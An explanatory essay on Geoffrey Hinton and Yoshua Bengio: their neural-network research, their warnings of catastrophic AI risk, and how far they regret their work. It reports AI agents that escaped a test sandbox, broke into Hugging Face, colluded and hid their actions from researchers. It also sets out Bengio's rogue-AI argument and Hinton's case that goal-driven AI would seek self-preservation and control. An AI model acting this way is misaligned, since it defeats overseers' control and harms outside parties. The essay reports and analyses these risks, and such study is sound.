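# Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio on having built the technology they now fear

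## What did Hinton and Bengio build, and why do they fear it?

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are computer scientists whose research on neural networks underlies most of today's artificial intelligence (AI), including chatbots such as ChatGPT. Hinton is an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. He left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, a large research institute in Montréal. In the spring of 2023, both men began warning publicly that AI could lead to catastrophe, possibly human extinction.

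For much of their careers, few colleagues shared their enthusiasm for neural networks. According to ACM (2019), the computing society behind the Turing Award, they were part of a small group that stayed committed to the approach in the early 2000s despite scepticism. The society gave them the 2018 award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, together with Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook. LeCun rejects the other two's fears, so helping to invent the technology does not by itself settle what to think of it.

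### Networks that learn from their errors

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and it learns by adjusting the strengths of the connections. An ordinary program instead follows instructions that a programmer wrote. Each unit in a network takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each number by the strength (the "weight") of its connection, adds up the results and passes on a new number that depends on the sum. The units sit in layers. The pixels of a photograph go in at one end and a label such as "cat" comes out at the other, though no programmer has written rules for what a cat looks like. What the network can do depends on its weights, so the problem is to find good ones.

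Backpropagation is the method that works out how each connection should change to reduce the network's errors. The network first processes an example with whatever weights it has, and the program measures the error E, the gap between the actual output and the desired one. It then works backwards from the output, layer by layer, and uses the chain rule of calculus to compute a slope for every weight w: how fast the error would rise if that weight rose slightly. Finally it moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

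new w = w − η × (∂E/∂w)

Here ∂E/∂w is the slope and η is a small number that sets the step size. If a weight is 0.50, its slope is 2, and η is 0.01, the weight drops to 0.48. Training repeats this for every weight over many examples.

The middle of a neural network had always been the hard part to train, because a trainer knows what the last layer should produce but not what the "hidden" units between input and output should do. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) showed that hidden units learn to represent important features of the task on their own as the network is repeatedly adjusted, which earlier, simpler methods could not achieve. Others, including LeCun, had also worked out versions of the method.

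The approach took another quarter of a century to win over the field. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a network with 60 million adjustable numbers on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. On new photographs, the network's five best guesses missed the right category 18.9% of the time, considerably better than earlier systems. Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, Hinton's doctoral students, entered the network, which became known as AlexNet, in the 2012 ImageNet contest for image recognition. According to ACM, it almost halved the error rate. "They did much better than the existing technology," Hinton said in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*. Fast graphics chips and very large data sets, neither of which existed in 1986, contributed a good deal to this success.

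### From words to transformers

Bengio's best-known work is on language models, which assign a probability to each word that might come next in a text. Most sentences never appear in a model's training text, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ possible sequences of five words. The usual models of the 1990s dealt with this by combining very short runs of words that did appear there. Bengio, Ducharme and Vincent (2000), in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, instead trained a neural network to learn a list of numbers for each word, so that words with similar uses had similar numbers. A network trained on "the nurse drove to the clinic" can then give a decent probability to "the doctor drove to the hospital", even if that sentence wasn't in its training text. On two collections of text, the method clearly beat one of the best existing models, which predicted each word from the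 two before it. Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) published a fuller version under the same title.

Attention, the idea that leads most directly to ChatGPT, came out of work on translation. Neural translation programs at the time compressed each source sentence, however long, into a fixed-length list of numbers and translated from that list alone. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this was a bottleneck. They let the network look back over the source sentence each time it chose a word and give more weight to the parts that mattered for that word. From English to French, their program performed about as well as the best conventional systems. Attention then led to the transformer, the network design used in today's large language models, as Bengio recounts in his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological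 Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*.

Neither man built ChatGPT. But ChatGPT is a neural network that learns by backpropagation, predicts the next word and relies on attention throughout.

### Two changes of mind

Hinton had thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or more. By the spring of 2023 he had changed his mind, largely because digital machines have an advantage whose importance he had not foreseen. He has explained this advantage in several interviews, including the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*.

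The advantage is that a digital network can be copied. A company can run the same network on a thousand machines and give each copy different text to learn from. Each copy works out how its own weights should change, the machines average the changes, and every copy applies the average, so all thousand benefit from what each one read. People cannot do this, because no two brains have the same wiring and the connection strengths in one head would be useless in another. They have to put what they know into words, which is why Hinton told The New Yorker that AIs share knowledge with one another much better than people do. Bengio, who found the argument persuasive, puts the rate of human speech at 39 bits per second. At that rate, reading out a trillion weights of 16 bits each would take some 13,000 years.

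Engineers already train large networks across many machines in this way, so the copying itself is not in dispute. It implies only that if a machine learned as well as a person does, it would soon surpass any person through copying. Whether machines do learn that well is a separate question, which the chatbots settled for Bengio.

Before 2023, Bengio thought human-level AI was "decades to centuries away". When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by its abilities than reassured by its flaws. OpenAI's next model, GPT-4, reasoned visibly better. It struck him that the design had probably not changed in any fundamental way, and that the gains came from more computing power and more or better training. He had also spent two years on his own method, which might supply the deliberate reasoning these systems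 still lacked. In 2023 he revised his estimate to 5 to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043, with 90% confidence. *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* gives his old range as 20 to 100 years and calls the new one a 95% interval. These figures are an expert's considered guess, so the difference between 90% and 95% is not meaningful.

### How a rogue AI might come about

An early date is alarming only if such a system would be dangerous. In his May 2023 blog post *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio argues that it could be, laying out his reasoning almost like a proof.

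It defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous AI system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans, and an autonomous goal-directed entity as one that sets its own goals and acts on them. Those goals may be only subgoals, steps towards something a person asked for, so the argument doesn't require a machine that rebels.

The first hypothesis is that human-level intelligence is possible in a machine because brains are biological machines. Bengio argues that anyone who denies this must believe either that intelligence requires something supernatural or that it depends on the material it runs on. The second hypothesis is that a computer able to learn as well as a person would generally surpass people, both for the reason Hinton gives and because computers can take in the whole internet.

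Three claims follow:

1. Somebody could build an autonomous, goal-directed superintelligence, meaning an AI more capable than people across the board. Researchers already know how to train systems to pursue goals, if less capable ones.
2. Such a system would be potentially rogue unless its goals strictly included the well-being of humanity and the biosphere.
3. Somebody could therefore build a rogue AI as soon as the principles of superintelligence are known, since two decades of research have found no dependable way to give a machine the right goals.

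The word "could" matters because the proof, if one accepts the hypotheses, establishes only a possibility, not how likely it is. The second claim is nearly true by definition, since a system counts as potentially rogue whenever nobody can guarantee its good behaviour. Bengio acknowledges both points and spends the rest of the post on how the possibility might become fact.

The fastest route is for someone to build such a system on purpose. Few people want to destroy humanity and hardly any have the means, but a public recipe and cheap hardware would give more people the means. A nuclear bomb, by comparison, takes enormous capital and expertise to build and destroys only one city. Bengio also points out that users needed only a few months to find prompts that bypassed ChatGPT's built-in restrictions.

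An AI could also cause harm without ill will if its goal were misaligned, meaning that it didn't match what people really wanted. Asked to fix climate change, an AI might design a virus that kills much of the human population, because people are the main obstacle and its instructions did not spell out what counted as harm. Bengio compares this to corporations. Society wants them to provide useful goods but tells them to maximise profit within the law, so they exploit loopholes, pollute and lobby to change the law.

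Competitive pressure makes both more likely. Companies chasing market share and armies preparing for cyberwar may find that systems with more autonomy perform better. Others copy whatever performs best, which selects for autonomy much as evolution does, without anyone choosing that result. Bengio proposed banning autonomy for systems more powerful than GPT-4 and building AI that only answers questions about the world.

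### Who else would be in the fight

The argument does seem to be missing a step. When the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, summarised the post in its newsletter, a reader objected that a rogue AI would face people with superhuman or nearly superhuman AIs of their own, rather than the humanity of 2023, and would have to beat those AIs too. The reader added that this was the most common objection from sceptics who accept that human-level AI is likely.

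The FAQ has a place for the point. Bengio invites readers to estimate the risk from four probabilities:

risk ≈ A × [1 − (1 − B)(1 − C)] × (1 − D)

A is the chance that within ten years a midsize company could afford to build superhuman AI. B is the chance that someone would then deliberately give it a catastrophic goal, and C is the chance that someone would make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. D is the chance that our defences would hold anyway. If A, B and C are each set at one half for illustration, the risk is just under 4% when D is 90% and about 19% when D is 50%. The risk therefore depends heavily on D, but Bengio's wording limits D to "existing defensive measures", which is what the objector disputes.

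His reasoning allows the reply that defenders need safe AI, and nobody yet knows how to build a superhuman AI that is safe. They also need it in time. Bengio worries most that a discovery, scaled up with computing power already available, could make one system far more capable than all the others, so that for a while no defending AI could match it. He concedes that many varied, safe AIs of similar ability would help, and that society could adapt if progress were slow enough. The disagreement therefore depends on whether AI abilities improve gradually or suddenly, and the post gives no evidence on that.

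### Where the fears stand in late 2026

The post said that language models had "little or no agency", though programmers could turn them into goal-driven systems. AI companies have since done this by building agents, language models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, and some of these have escaped their makers' control.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two of its models in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off. The models reached the open internet and broke into another firm, Hugging Face, looking for material that might help them complete the test, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026). *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs of such behaviour. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed break-ins by their own AI, according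 to Egan's *Godfather of AI* (2026).

This is a small example of Bengio's misaligned goal, because people set a task and the system found a harmful step towards it. It is a long way from superintelligence, and it also gives the objector some support, since Hugging Face said it had detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI. That did not much comfort Hinton, who told a conference in Las Vegas that August that a defender has to succeed every time, while an attacker needs to succeed only once.

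In September, Hinton described the danger in terms close to those Bengio had used three years earlier. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports his example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent one would conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. A really smart one would understand that people wanted less carbon dioxide to make the world better to live in. More intelligence might therefore prevent the crude misreading, a possibility that Bengio's virus example leaves out. But Hinton thinks a system whose main concern is its assigned goal would still have reason to protect its own existence and take control from people, because both would help it achieve that goal. He cited the Hugging Face agents, which had worked together and hidden what they did from the researchers.

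Hinton has put the chance that AI eventually wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%. But he also said in Las Vegas that nobody has a clue what AI will be like in ten years, so the figure is better taken as a measure of his worry than as a forecast. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist on the same panel, complained of "doomerism" and "fear-mongering", and was equally critical of utopian talk. Egan reports that Hinton defended himself by saying that companies investing in AI have an interest in telling people it will not go rogue.

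## Do they regret their work?

Hinton's best-known remark about his own part dates from the week he left Google. *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead* (Metz, 2023) broke the news of his departure in The New York Times on 1 May 2023. Metz paraphrased Hinton's regret: "A part of him, he said, now regrets his life's work." He then quoted Hinton, who said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

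So the word "regrets" is the reporter's. It is a reasonable summary, since Hinton's need to console himself suggests some regret. But other outlets made the regret sound stronger. On the same day, Fortune (2023) wrote that Hinton regretted the work he had devoted his life to, leaving out "a part of him", and gave the possible misuse of AI as the reason. It also presented his excuse and a remark about how hard it is to stop "bad actors" as one statement, although several paragraphs separate them in Metz's article.

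Metz also reports that when people asked Hinton how he could work on something potentially dangerous, he used to paraphrase Robert Oppenheimer, who led the American effort to build the atomic bomb: when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it. Hinton was not claiming that the technology was safe, and by 2023 he had stopped giving this answer. He did object to military work, though. In the 1980s he left Carnegie Mellon University for Canada because he was reluctant to take money from the Pentagon, which then funded most AI research in the United States.

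### The departure from Google

On the day the article came out, Hinton wrote on Twitter that he had left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that the company "has acted very responsibly", as Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* reports. His explanation corrects the impression that he resigned out of remorse or in protest.

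He went further in December 2025, in a conversation with the media executive Jany Hejuan Zhao, who published the transcript as *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025). Hinton said he was already leaving because he had turned 75, the age at which he had always planned to retire, but he timed his departure so that he could speak freely to the Times on 1 May. He wanted to warn people that AI might take control once it was smarter than they were, a danger he thought they understood less well than misuse. He still thought that Google had behaved fairly responsibly up to 2023, because it had built large chatbots early and not released them, though he added that it was partly protecting its search business.

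Hinton's resignation is weak evidence of regret, because he was about to leave the job anyway and chose a moment when people would listen.

### Guilty regret and hindsight regret

Within months, journalists were reporting the opposite. Joshua Rothman, who profiled Hinton for The New Yorker, said on WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton* that Hinton "doesn't regret what he did". In October 2023, CBS's 60 Minutes reported that he had no regrets, because of AI's potential for good. Hogg (2023) covered the same interview under a darker headline, *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’*.

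These are also paraphrases, and "regret" is an ambiguous word. In October 2024, when the Nobel committee announced Hinton's prize and reporters asked him about regrets, he said there were two kinds and that he had only one of them.

Hinton says he does not feel what he calls guilty regret, which is regret for doing something you knew at the time was wrong. What he feels can be called hindsight regret, which is regret for something you would do again with the same knowledge but that may turn out badly. In December 2024 he also said he wished he had thought about safety earlier, which is slightly at odds with the idea that he would do the same again. Presumably he would still do the research but wishes he had worried sooner.

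The fullest version is in Zhao's transcript. Hinton said that while he was helping to develop AI, he expected it to be mainly good and to greatly benefit productivity, healthcare and education, and he "wasn't very aware of the risks". With the same knowledge, he said, "I would do the same thing again". But he regretted "a bit" that AI was arriving faster than expected, perhaps too fast for people to work out how to live with it.

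Even here, the reporting has tidied up Hinton's words. In the transcript he says that he wasn't very aware of the risks, "and so I don't feel…", then breaks off and starts a new sentence. *Hinton Says He Feels A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt* (Sun, 2025), a news report on the same conversation, completes the sentence with "guilty". He does use the word a minute later in the transcript, but says only that he doesn't feel "that guilty", because many others were working on similar ideas and his absence would have delayed things by only a week or two. The news report therefore presents his ignorance of the risks as his reason for not feeling guilty, while his only completed sentence about guilt in the transcript relies on an independent defence, that he was replaceable.

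### "Very sad"

Hinton described his mood in darker terms in 2026. In January he told the BBC programme Newsnight, "It makes me very sad that I put my life into developing this stuff". He added that the technology was now extremely dangerous and that people weren't taking the dangers seriously enough. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported this as Hinton saying he regretted the technology.

Hinton's other answers in the interview suggest that he doesn't regret his work. According to a summary, Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), he said he would not undo the development of AI. He said it would have happened without him and that, with the same knowledge, he would make the same decisions again. Asked what made him proud, he talked about AI tutors, which can answer a child's own questions, whereas a teacher in front of a class mostly answers questions the children haven't asked. Although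 the danger was coming sooner than he had expected, one of the benefits he had counted on was delayed. He admitted that his 2016 forecast, that AI would be reading all medical scans within five years, had been too early by a factor of two or perhaps three.

TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off never developing* reports that in November 2026 Hinton told The Guardian that humanity might have been better off never developing AI. He said in the same interview that an AI crisis could cause widespread power cuts and serious disruption to finance as early as the end of 2026 or in 2027, and compared such crises to the Chernobyl nuclear disaster, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Hinton*. He also expected mass unemployment and a wider gap between rich and poor. Fortune (2025) had already quoted him predicting "massive unemployment and a huge rise in profits",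 though he still saw benefits in AI at the time.

### Do his answers conflict?

Hinton and Bengio mostly don't regret their work. Hinton still thinks his choices were right given what he knew when he made them, and that view has hardly changed since 2024. But he has become much more negative about the outcome. In December 2025 he regretted the pace "a bit", and eleven months later he wondered whether AI should exist at all. When reporters ask whether he has regrets, he says yes or no depending on whether he thinks they mean the outcome or his choices.

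He would make the same choices again with the knowledge he had decades ago, but that doesn't explain why he would refuse to undo AI today. He would be making that decision with what he knows now, including his own estimate of how likely AI is to wipe out humanity. He could reply that he is still unsure whether AI will do more harm than good, and his "might" in November leaves room for that. But the reason he gave was that others would have developed AI without him, so removing his work would have made almost no difference. His composure therefore depends a good deal on his estimate of how much his work sped up AI. If it had brought AI forward by ten years instead of a week, he would find it much harder to say "no, I wouldn't undo it."

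### Bengio and the BBC headline

Bengio has also had trouble with a headline. On 31 May 2023 the BBC published an interview with him titled "AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio feels 'lost' over life's work", and other outlets picked it up at once. *One of A.I.’s 3 ‘godfathers’ says he has regrets* (Pringle, 2023) and *‘I feel lost’* (Reynolds) both quote him as saying that it is "challenging, emotionally speaking" for people inside the AI sector, and then, "You could say I feel lost. But you have to keep going". Both reports drew on the BBC, so they count as one source. Pringle's headline went further than the BBC's by attributing "regrets" to him, a word that appears in none of Bengio's quotations.

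In his August 2023 essay, Bengio called the BBC's headline "a statement I never made", to the BBC or to anyone else. By his account, he told the interviewer the same sentence about the emotional challenge, but ended it by saying that this is hardest for people like him, whose career and "identity" rest on the belief that their work does good. Pringle and Reynolds do not include that ending.

The dispute is over the word "lost" and what it referred to, not whether Bengio gave the interview or was troubled. In the quotation, "You could say I feel lost", he doesn't say what he feels lost about, and the BBC added "over life's work". He and the BBC's reporter can both be right if he is denying only that he felt lost over his life's work, but the quotation is wrong if he means he never said he felt lost at all. He never mentions the quoted sentence in the essay, so his text fits either reading.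 The narrower one is more likely because it doesn't require anyone to have invented a quotation.

The ending he restored does little to support his complaint, because the difficulty it describes, for people who built their identity on doing good, is very close to a doubt about his life's work. Still, he is right that doubting where his work was heading is different from disowning the decades behind it. He explains that he was changing his mind about his work "in its current trajectory", which was to close the gap between existing AI and human intelligence, and about whether that was in line with his values.

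He came closer to regret in another part of the BBC interview, which Pringle also quotes, when he compared AI to climate change. People have already emitted a lot of carbon, he said, and "it would be better if we hadn't", but they can still decide what to do next.

### "Wrong and short-sighted"

In the essay, Bengio criticizes himself more searchingly than Hinton ever has in public. He writes that he treated AI as pure science for most of a career that began in 1986. He wanted to know whether a few simple principles could explain intelligence, as a few laws explain much of physics. He did not consider that such knowledge could be used for harm as well as good, because his results seemed so far from human abilities. He now thinks he was "wrong and short-sighted" to ignore this. It had also never occurred to him that some computer code should not be in everyone's hands.

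As companies began to use neural networks widely, Bengio worked on the ethics of AI. He helped to produce the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI in 2017 and 2018, and led a working group on responsible AI for an international partnership from 2020 to 2022. But he was thinking about discrimination and about weapons that choose their own targets. He assumed that regulation could deal with these problems and that AI was generally heading in a good direction.

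Bengio had been warned about the danger. He read and evaluated *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, before it was published. Russell argued that misaligned AI could threaten humanity's existence if people lost control of it. Bengio says he understood the argument intellectually but did not take in what it meant for him and his career. He kept feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way".

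He lists the reasons he had for this at the time. Human-level AI seemed very far off, and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that it was hard to feel threatened by them. He expected society to benefit greatly long before any danger arrived, and nobody could design safety measures for machines that nobody knew how to build. These are decent arguments, but they all depend on the danger being far away, so they lost most of their force when he changed his estimate in 2023.

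Bengio thinks feelings played a part as well as arguments. Most people want to see themselves as good and their work as useful, and that feeling keeps them going. It hurts to think they may have contributed to something hugely destructive, so they push the thought aside or reach for a reassuring argument. He includes himself, and admits that on some days he would still like to brush these thoughts away. He also writes that when he thought about what might go wrong, he could not keep his grandson, then 20 months old, out of his mind.

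This explanation is psychologically plausible, but it doesn't show that the reassuring arguments are false. LeCun has as much of his life invested in neural networks as the other two, and his arguments should still be judged on their merits. Pringle quotes his view that intelligence doesn't by itself produce a drive to dominate, and that people confuse the two because dominance was useful to our primate ancestors. LeCun also says that slowing research would only reduce the knowledge needed to make AI safer. The same kind of psychological explanation could be applied to Bengio, since it may be flattering to have invented something powerful enough to end the world. He partly anticipates this, saying that cognitive biases are probably still affecting his thinking and asking both camps to examine the feelings behind their certainty.

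Bengio's admission doesn't quite fit either of Hinton's two kinds of regret. It isn't guilty regret, because he did not know his work was wrong when he did it. But he had read the warning and set it aside, so hindsight regret, which involves no fault in the original decision, seems too lenient a description. He also rejects the comfort that 60 Minutes attributed to Hinton. He writes that the benefits of AI are not enough to compensate if the possible harms include misuse on the scale of nuclear war or the end of humanity.

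### What each did next

Hinton became a full-time critic. He told Zhao that he was too old to do more research and that his job now was to warn people. Ma reports that Hinton addressed a briefing on AI for US senators in September 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that he joined 400 scientists in October in calling for a global body to contain AI.

Hinton told Zhao that a baby can control its mother because evolution made mothers care, and that he knows of no other case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He would like engineers to build AI that cares about people in the same way, and thinks such an AI would not want to rewrite its own code to stop caring. He doesn't say how anyone would build this. He also suggests that countries set up research institutes to test ways of making AI not want to take over, and share the results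 without revealing how their best systems work.

In *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, Kennedy (2026) presents Hinton as firmly in favor of slowing AI down. She asked him about the argument made by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, for pressing on in case China gets there first. He was glad that the company warned people about the dangers, but he was not convinced by its argument, which is much like the excuse he gave Metz.

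Bengio went back to the laboratory after reaching what he calls a "critically important conclusion" in 2023: nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable, and researchers, "myself included until now", were racing to build one anyway. He also drew a lesson from the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, who disagreed in 1939 about what caution required. Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10% and thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility. Szilard thought the conservative course was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Bengio thinks scientists should not claim more than the evidence supports, but decision-makers should act as Szilard did.

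Bengio's own precaution is Scientist AI, a design he and his colleagues proposed in the 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It develops his earlier suggestion of an AI that only answers questions about the world. One part of the system generates theories that could explain its observations. Another uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities, so that it stays uncertain where several theories fit the evidence. The system is meant to have no goals of its own and to take no actions. It could help human scientists, and it could also screen the actions of other companies' agents. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and a program would block the action if that probability was too high.

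In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montréal, to build it. The plan has an obvious weakness, because a user could repeatedly ask the system which action would best achieve a goal and then carry out the answers. It also requires a machine that reasons very well, which is the ability Bengio had been trying to give neural networks when he became alarmed in 2023.

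## Would AI have arrived as soon without them?

Hinton thinks AI would have arrived almost as soon without him. In his December 2025 conversation with Zhao, he said that without Newton or Einstein "things would have been delayed a lot", but that without him the delay might have been "a week or two". Zhao's introduction changes "a lot" to "decades", a figure Hinton didn't give. In January 2026, according to Stellar Moments, he told Newsnight that he "may have sped it up by a week or so".

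These are estimates of Hinton's counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened had he not acted. He didn't explain how he arrived at them, and nobody can test them. Sun quotes him as saying that it wouldn't have made much difference "if I hadn't chosen to work on it many years ago", so the estimates have to cover his whole career, including the students he trained.

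### Many inventors, slow computers

Backpropagation, the method by which neural networks learn from their errors, is good evidence that AI would have arrived almost as soon without them, because several people found it independently. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey of methods for computing slopes automatically, traces the idea to control theory in the 1960s. Historians often credit Seppo Linnainmaa with the first published description, in 1970. Paul Werbos described it more formally in 1974, and David Parker rediscovered it in 1985. Rumelhart's group, which included Hinton, learned of Parker's work only after discovering the method themselves. *Introduction to Engineering Mathematics and Analysis* (2023) adds LeCun, who published a version in 1985.

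Linnainmaa's master's thesis never mentioned neural networks, and Werbos first applied the efficient method to them in 1981, according to *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014). Its author, Jürgen Schmidhuber, has a stake in this, since he has long complained that Hinton, Bengio and LeCun get credit that others deserve. But Hinton agrees with him about backpropagation. "We didn't invent it," he told the computer scientist Tom Mitchell in a podcast interview. He also said he withdrew as an author of the books in which Rumelhart and James McClelland presented backpropagation, because he had decided it was "a silly idea" and that a rival method was the future.

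The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that once the necessary knowledge exists, several scientists normally make the same discovery independently. He called this a "multiple". Removing one of them would delay the discovery only until another made it. For backpropagation in the mid-1980s, the delay would have been a matter of months.

Even a longer delay in the 1980s might not have delayed ChatGPT, because the research had to wait for data and faster computers anyway. Hinton told Mitchell that he and his colleagues thought in 1986 that they had solved everything, but that they actually needed more data and computing power. The computing power came from graphics chips, which companies developed for video games, and the data came from ImageNet, the huge collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li's team assembled. In 2009, passing on a former student's tip, Hinton told a conference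 of a thousand researchers to buy Nvidia's chips, which made their programs about 30 times as fast.

Once the chips and the data existed, other groups were close behind or ahead. Dan Cireşan and his colleagues in Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland trained neural networks on graphics chips and won a traffic-sign recognition contest in 2011. In the spring of 2012 they won another, for tracing nerve cells in microscope images. Hinton's students won the ImageNet contest, a much broader test, with their network AlexNet that autumn.

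### Why a week or two looks too low

According to Hinton, LeCun saw that a neural network could win the ImageNet contest, but the students and postdocs he asked to work on it all declined. So a researcher can recognize a promising idea and still have to wait for somebody to do the work. In Toronto, Sutskever insisted on the project, though Hinton admits that he "didn't really want to work on it". Hinton contributed several ideas to the design and bought Krizhevsky two graphics chips, which Krizhevsky kept in his bedroom. Krizhevsky wrote code that Hinton believes was much better for the purpose than anybody else's.

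The contest was held once a year, so without the Toronto entry a comparable victory there might not have come until 2013, although somebody could have published an equally good result elsewhere in the meantime. Hinton recalls that Andrew Zisserman, until then one of his most vigorous opponents, switched to neural networks after seeing the result, and that within about a year Zisserman's group was building better ones than Toronto's. This shows how fast a good laboratory could catch up once it was convinced, but not how soon it would have been convinced without AlexNet.

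For most of Hinton's career, hardly anyone was convinced that neural networks would work. His doctoral supervisor in Edinburgh gave up on them around the time Hinton arrived and spent five years trying to talk him out of them. Most AI researchers then favoured symbolic AI, which tries to reproduce reasoning by applying explicit rules to symbols. Hinton found people who took neural networks seriously only when he moved to San Diego. The journalist Robert Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, remembers him as an obscure scientist working outside the mainstream. Interest rose after the 1986 paper on backpropagation and then fell again. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) quotes Hinton recalling that machine-learning researchers "really lost interest in backpropagation" when other methods did better.

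The history of backpropagation therefore supports both sides. Linnainmaa's thesis was 16 years old by 1986, and it had not started a revolution in AI. Hinton and his co-authors then showed that the method could learn something interesting. In Hinton's example, a small network learned facts about how members of two families were related. Given a person and a relationship, it had to predict the person related in that way. He trained it on 104 facts and tested it on eight others. The network represented each person by six numbers, which turned out to stand for meaningful features such as nationality, generation and branch of the family. A referee later told Hinton that this example had persuaded *Nature* to publish the paper.

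Hinton now calls that network a "tiny language model", because it turned symbols into lists of numbers and used them to predict what came next. Bengio's language model of 2000 did this with real text on a far larger scale. It was a major advance, but its basic idea was 14 years old, so somebody else might well have made it work if Bengio hadn't.

The work of Hinton's students may be the best reason to doubt his figure. Hinton recalled in an interview for the University of Edinburgh that in 2009 two of them, George Dahl and Abdel-rahman Mohamed, showed that neural networks were slightly better than existing technology at the first stage of speech recognition. IBM, Microsoft and Google then switched to neural networks for that task. By the time AlexNet appeared, Hinton told Mitchell, the big companies had already seen the approach work for speech, so they realised that it wasn't limited to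 images. A world without Hinton might have lacked the speech result as well as AlexNet, so the companies' early interest may not show that industry would have adopted neural networks anyway.

Companies behaved as if such people were hard to find. After AlexNet, Hinton and his students set up a company just so that somebody could buy it, and Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind bid for it at auction. Hinton stopped the bidding at $44 million because he wanted to work at Google. One of the students, Ilya Sutskever, later co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist when it released ChatGPT. Some of these students would no doubt have done important work under another supervisor, but few laboratories would have encouraged them to do it on neural networks.

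Merton thought great scientists make a difference despite multiples, because each makes many discoveries that it would take a good number of other people to make. Hinton contributed to the 1986 paper, the speech result and AlexNet. Someone else might have produced each of these within a year or two, but all three would have needed a substitute, and whoever did the later work would have done it in a field with fewer believers.

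A delay of a week or two therefore seems too low an estimate for Hinton's whole career. Several months to a few years fits the history better, though that is a judgement. A delay of decades is unlikely because the field had to wait for chips and data anyway.

### What happens when a star scientist dies

The economists Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied a similar question in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They looked at 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61. Using keywords and the words in titles and abstracts, they identified the small subfields in which each scientist had recently been publishing, which gave them 3,076 subfields that had lost a star. They then compared how the number of papers changed after the death in these subfields and in 31,142 similar ones whose stars were still alive.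 The comparison matters because a subfield can grow or shrink for reasons unrelated to its star.

Papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison group. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%, which made up for the whole loss after five years because this second group was much larger to begin with. The number of the second group's papers that ended up in the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%. Most of the growth came from scientists who had previously done little or nothing in the subfield, and they tended to draw on ideas from outside it.

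Azoulay and colleagues suggest that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. The stars weren't blocking them through official positions, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on government funding panels and another three had edited journals. However, the newcomers came from other subjects and didn't publish more in total, so their old fields lost some of the work that the star's field gained.

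This finding supports Hinton only partly. It shows that a field can lose a leading scientist and soon publish as much as before, but the study measures the loss of scientists late in their careers, after they had published an average of 138 papers and trained many of their successors. Hinton was 61 in 2009, so the closest parallel would be a world in which he died that year, when backpropagation was long established and Krizhevsky and Sutskever were already nearby. Hinton's claim is about a world in which he never took up the subject.

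The newcomers also took their subfields in new directions. A count of papers can't show whether they reached the results the star would have reached, or how soon. If Hinton's place had gone to someone who preferred symbolic AI, the number of AI papers might have been the same while neural networks fell years behind. In 1990, few outsiders were waiting for Hinton to leave so they could enter his field, because most of them thought his approach didn't work.

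Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure, such as those that need very expensive equipment, where insiders are more likely to take over. They also leave open whether the findings hold in industry. AI research today is expensive and mostly done in industry. Their study is better evidence about what would happen if a leading AI scientist left now than about the decades when neural networks were unpopular.

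### One pioneer and a hundred

Suppose, though, that Hinton is right about the two weeks, and that the same is true of 99 other pioneers. If their effects simply add up, the 100 of them together brought AI forward by 200 weeks, or nearly four years, which is already much more than any of them would feel responsible for.

But effects don't simply add up when people can replace one another. Imagine that AI needs one breakthrough, and that 100 researchers are looking for it independently, each with the same small chance of finding it in any given week. The average wait is then inversely proportional to the number of people looking:

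average wait = 19,800 weeks ÷ number of researchers

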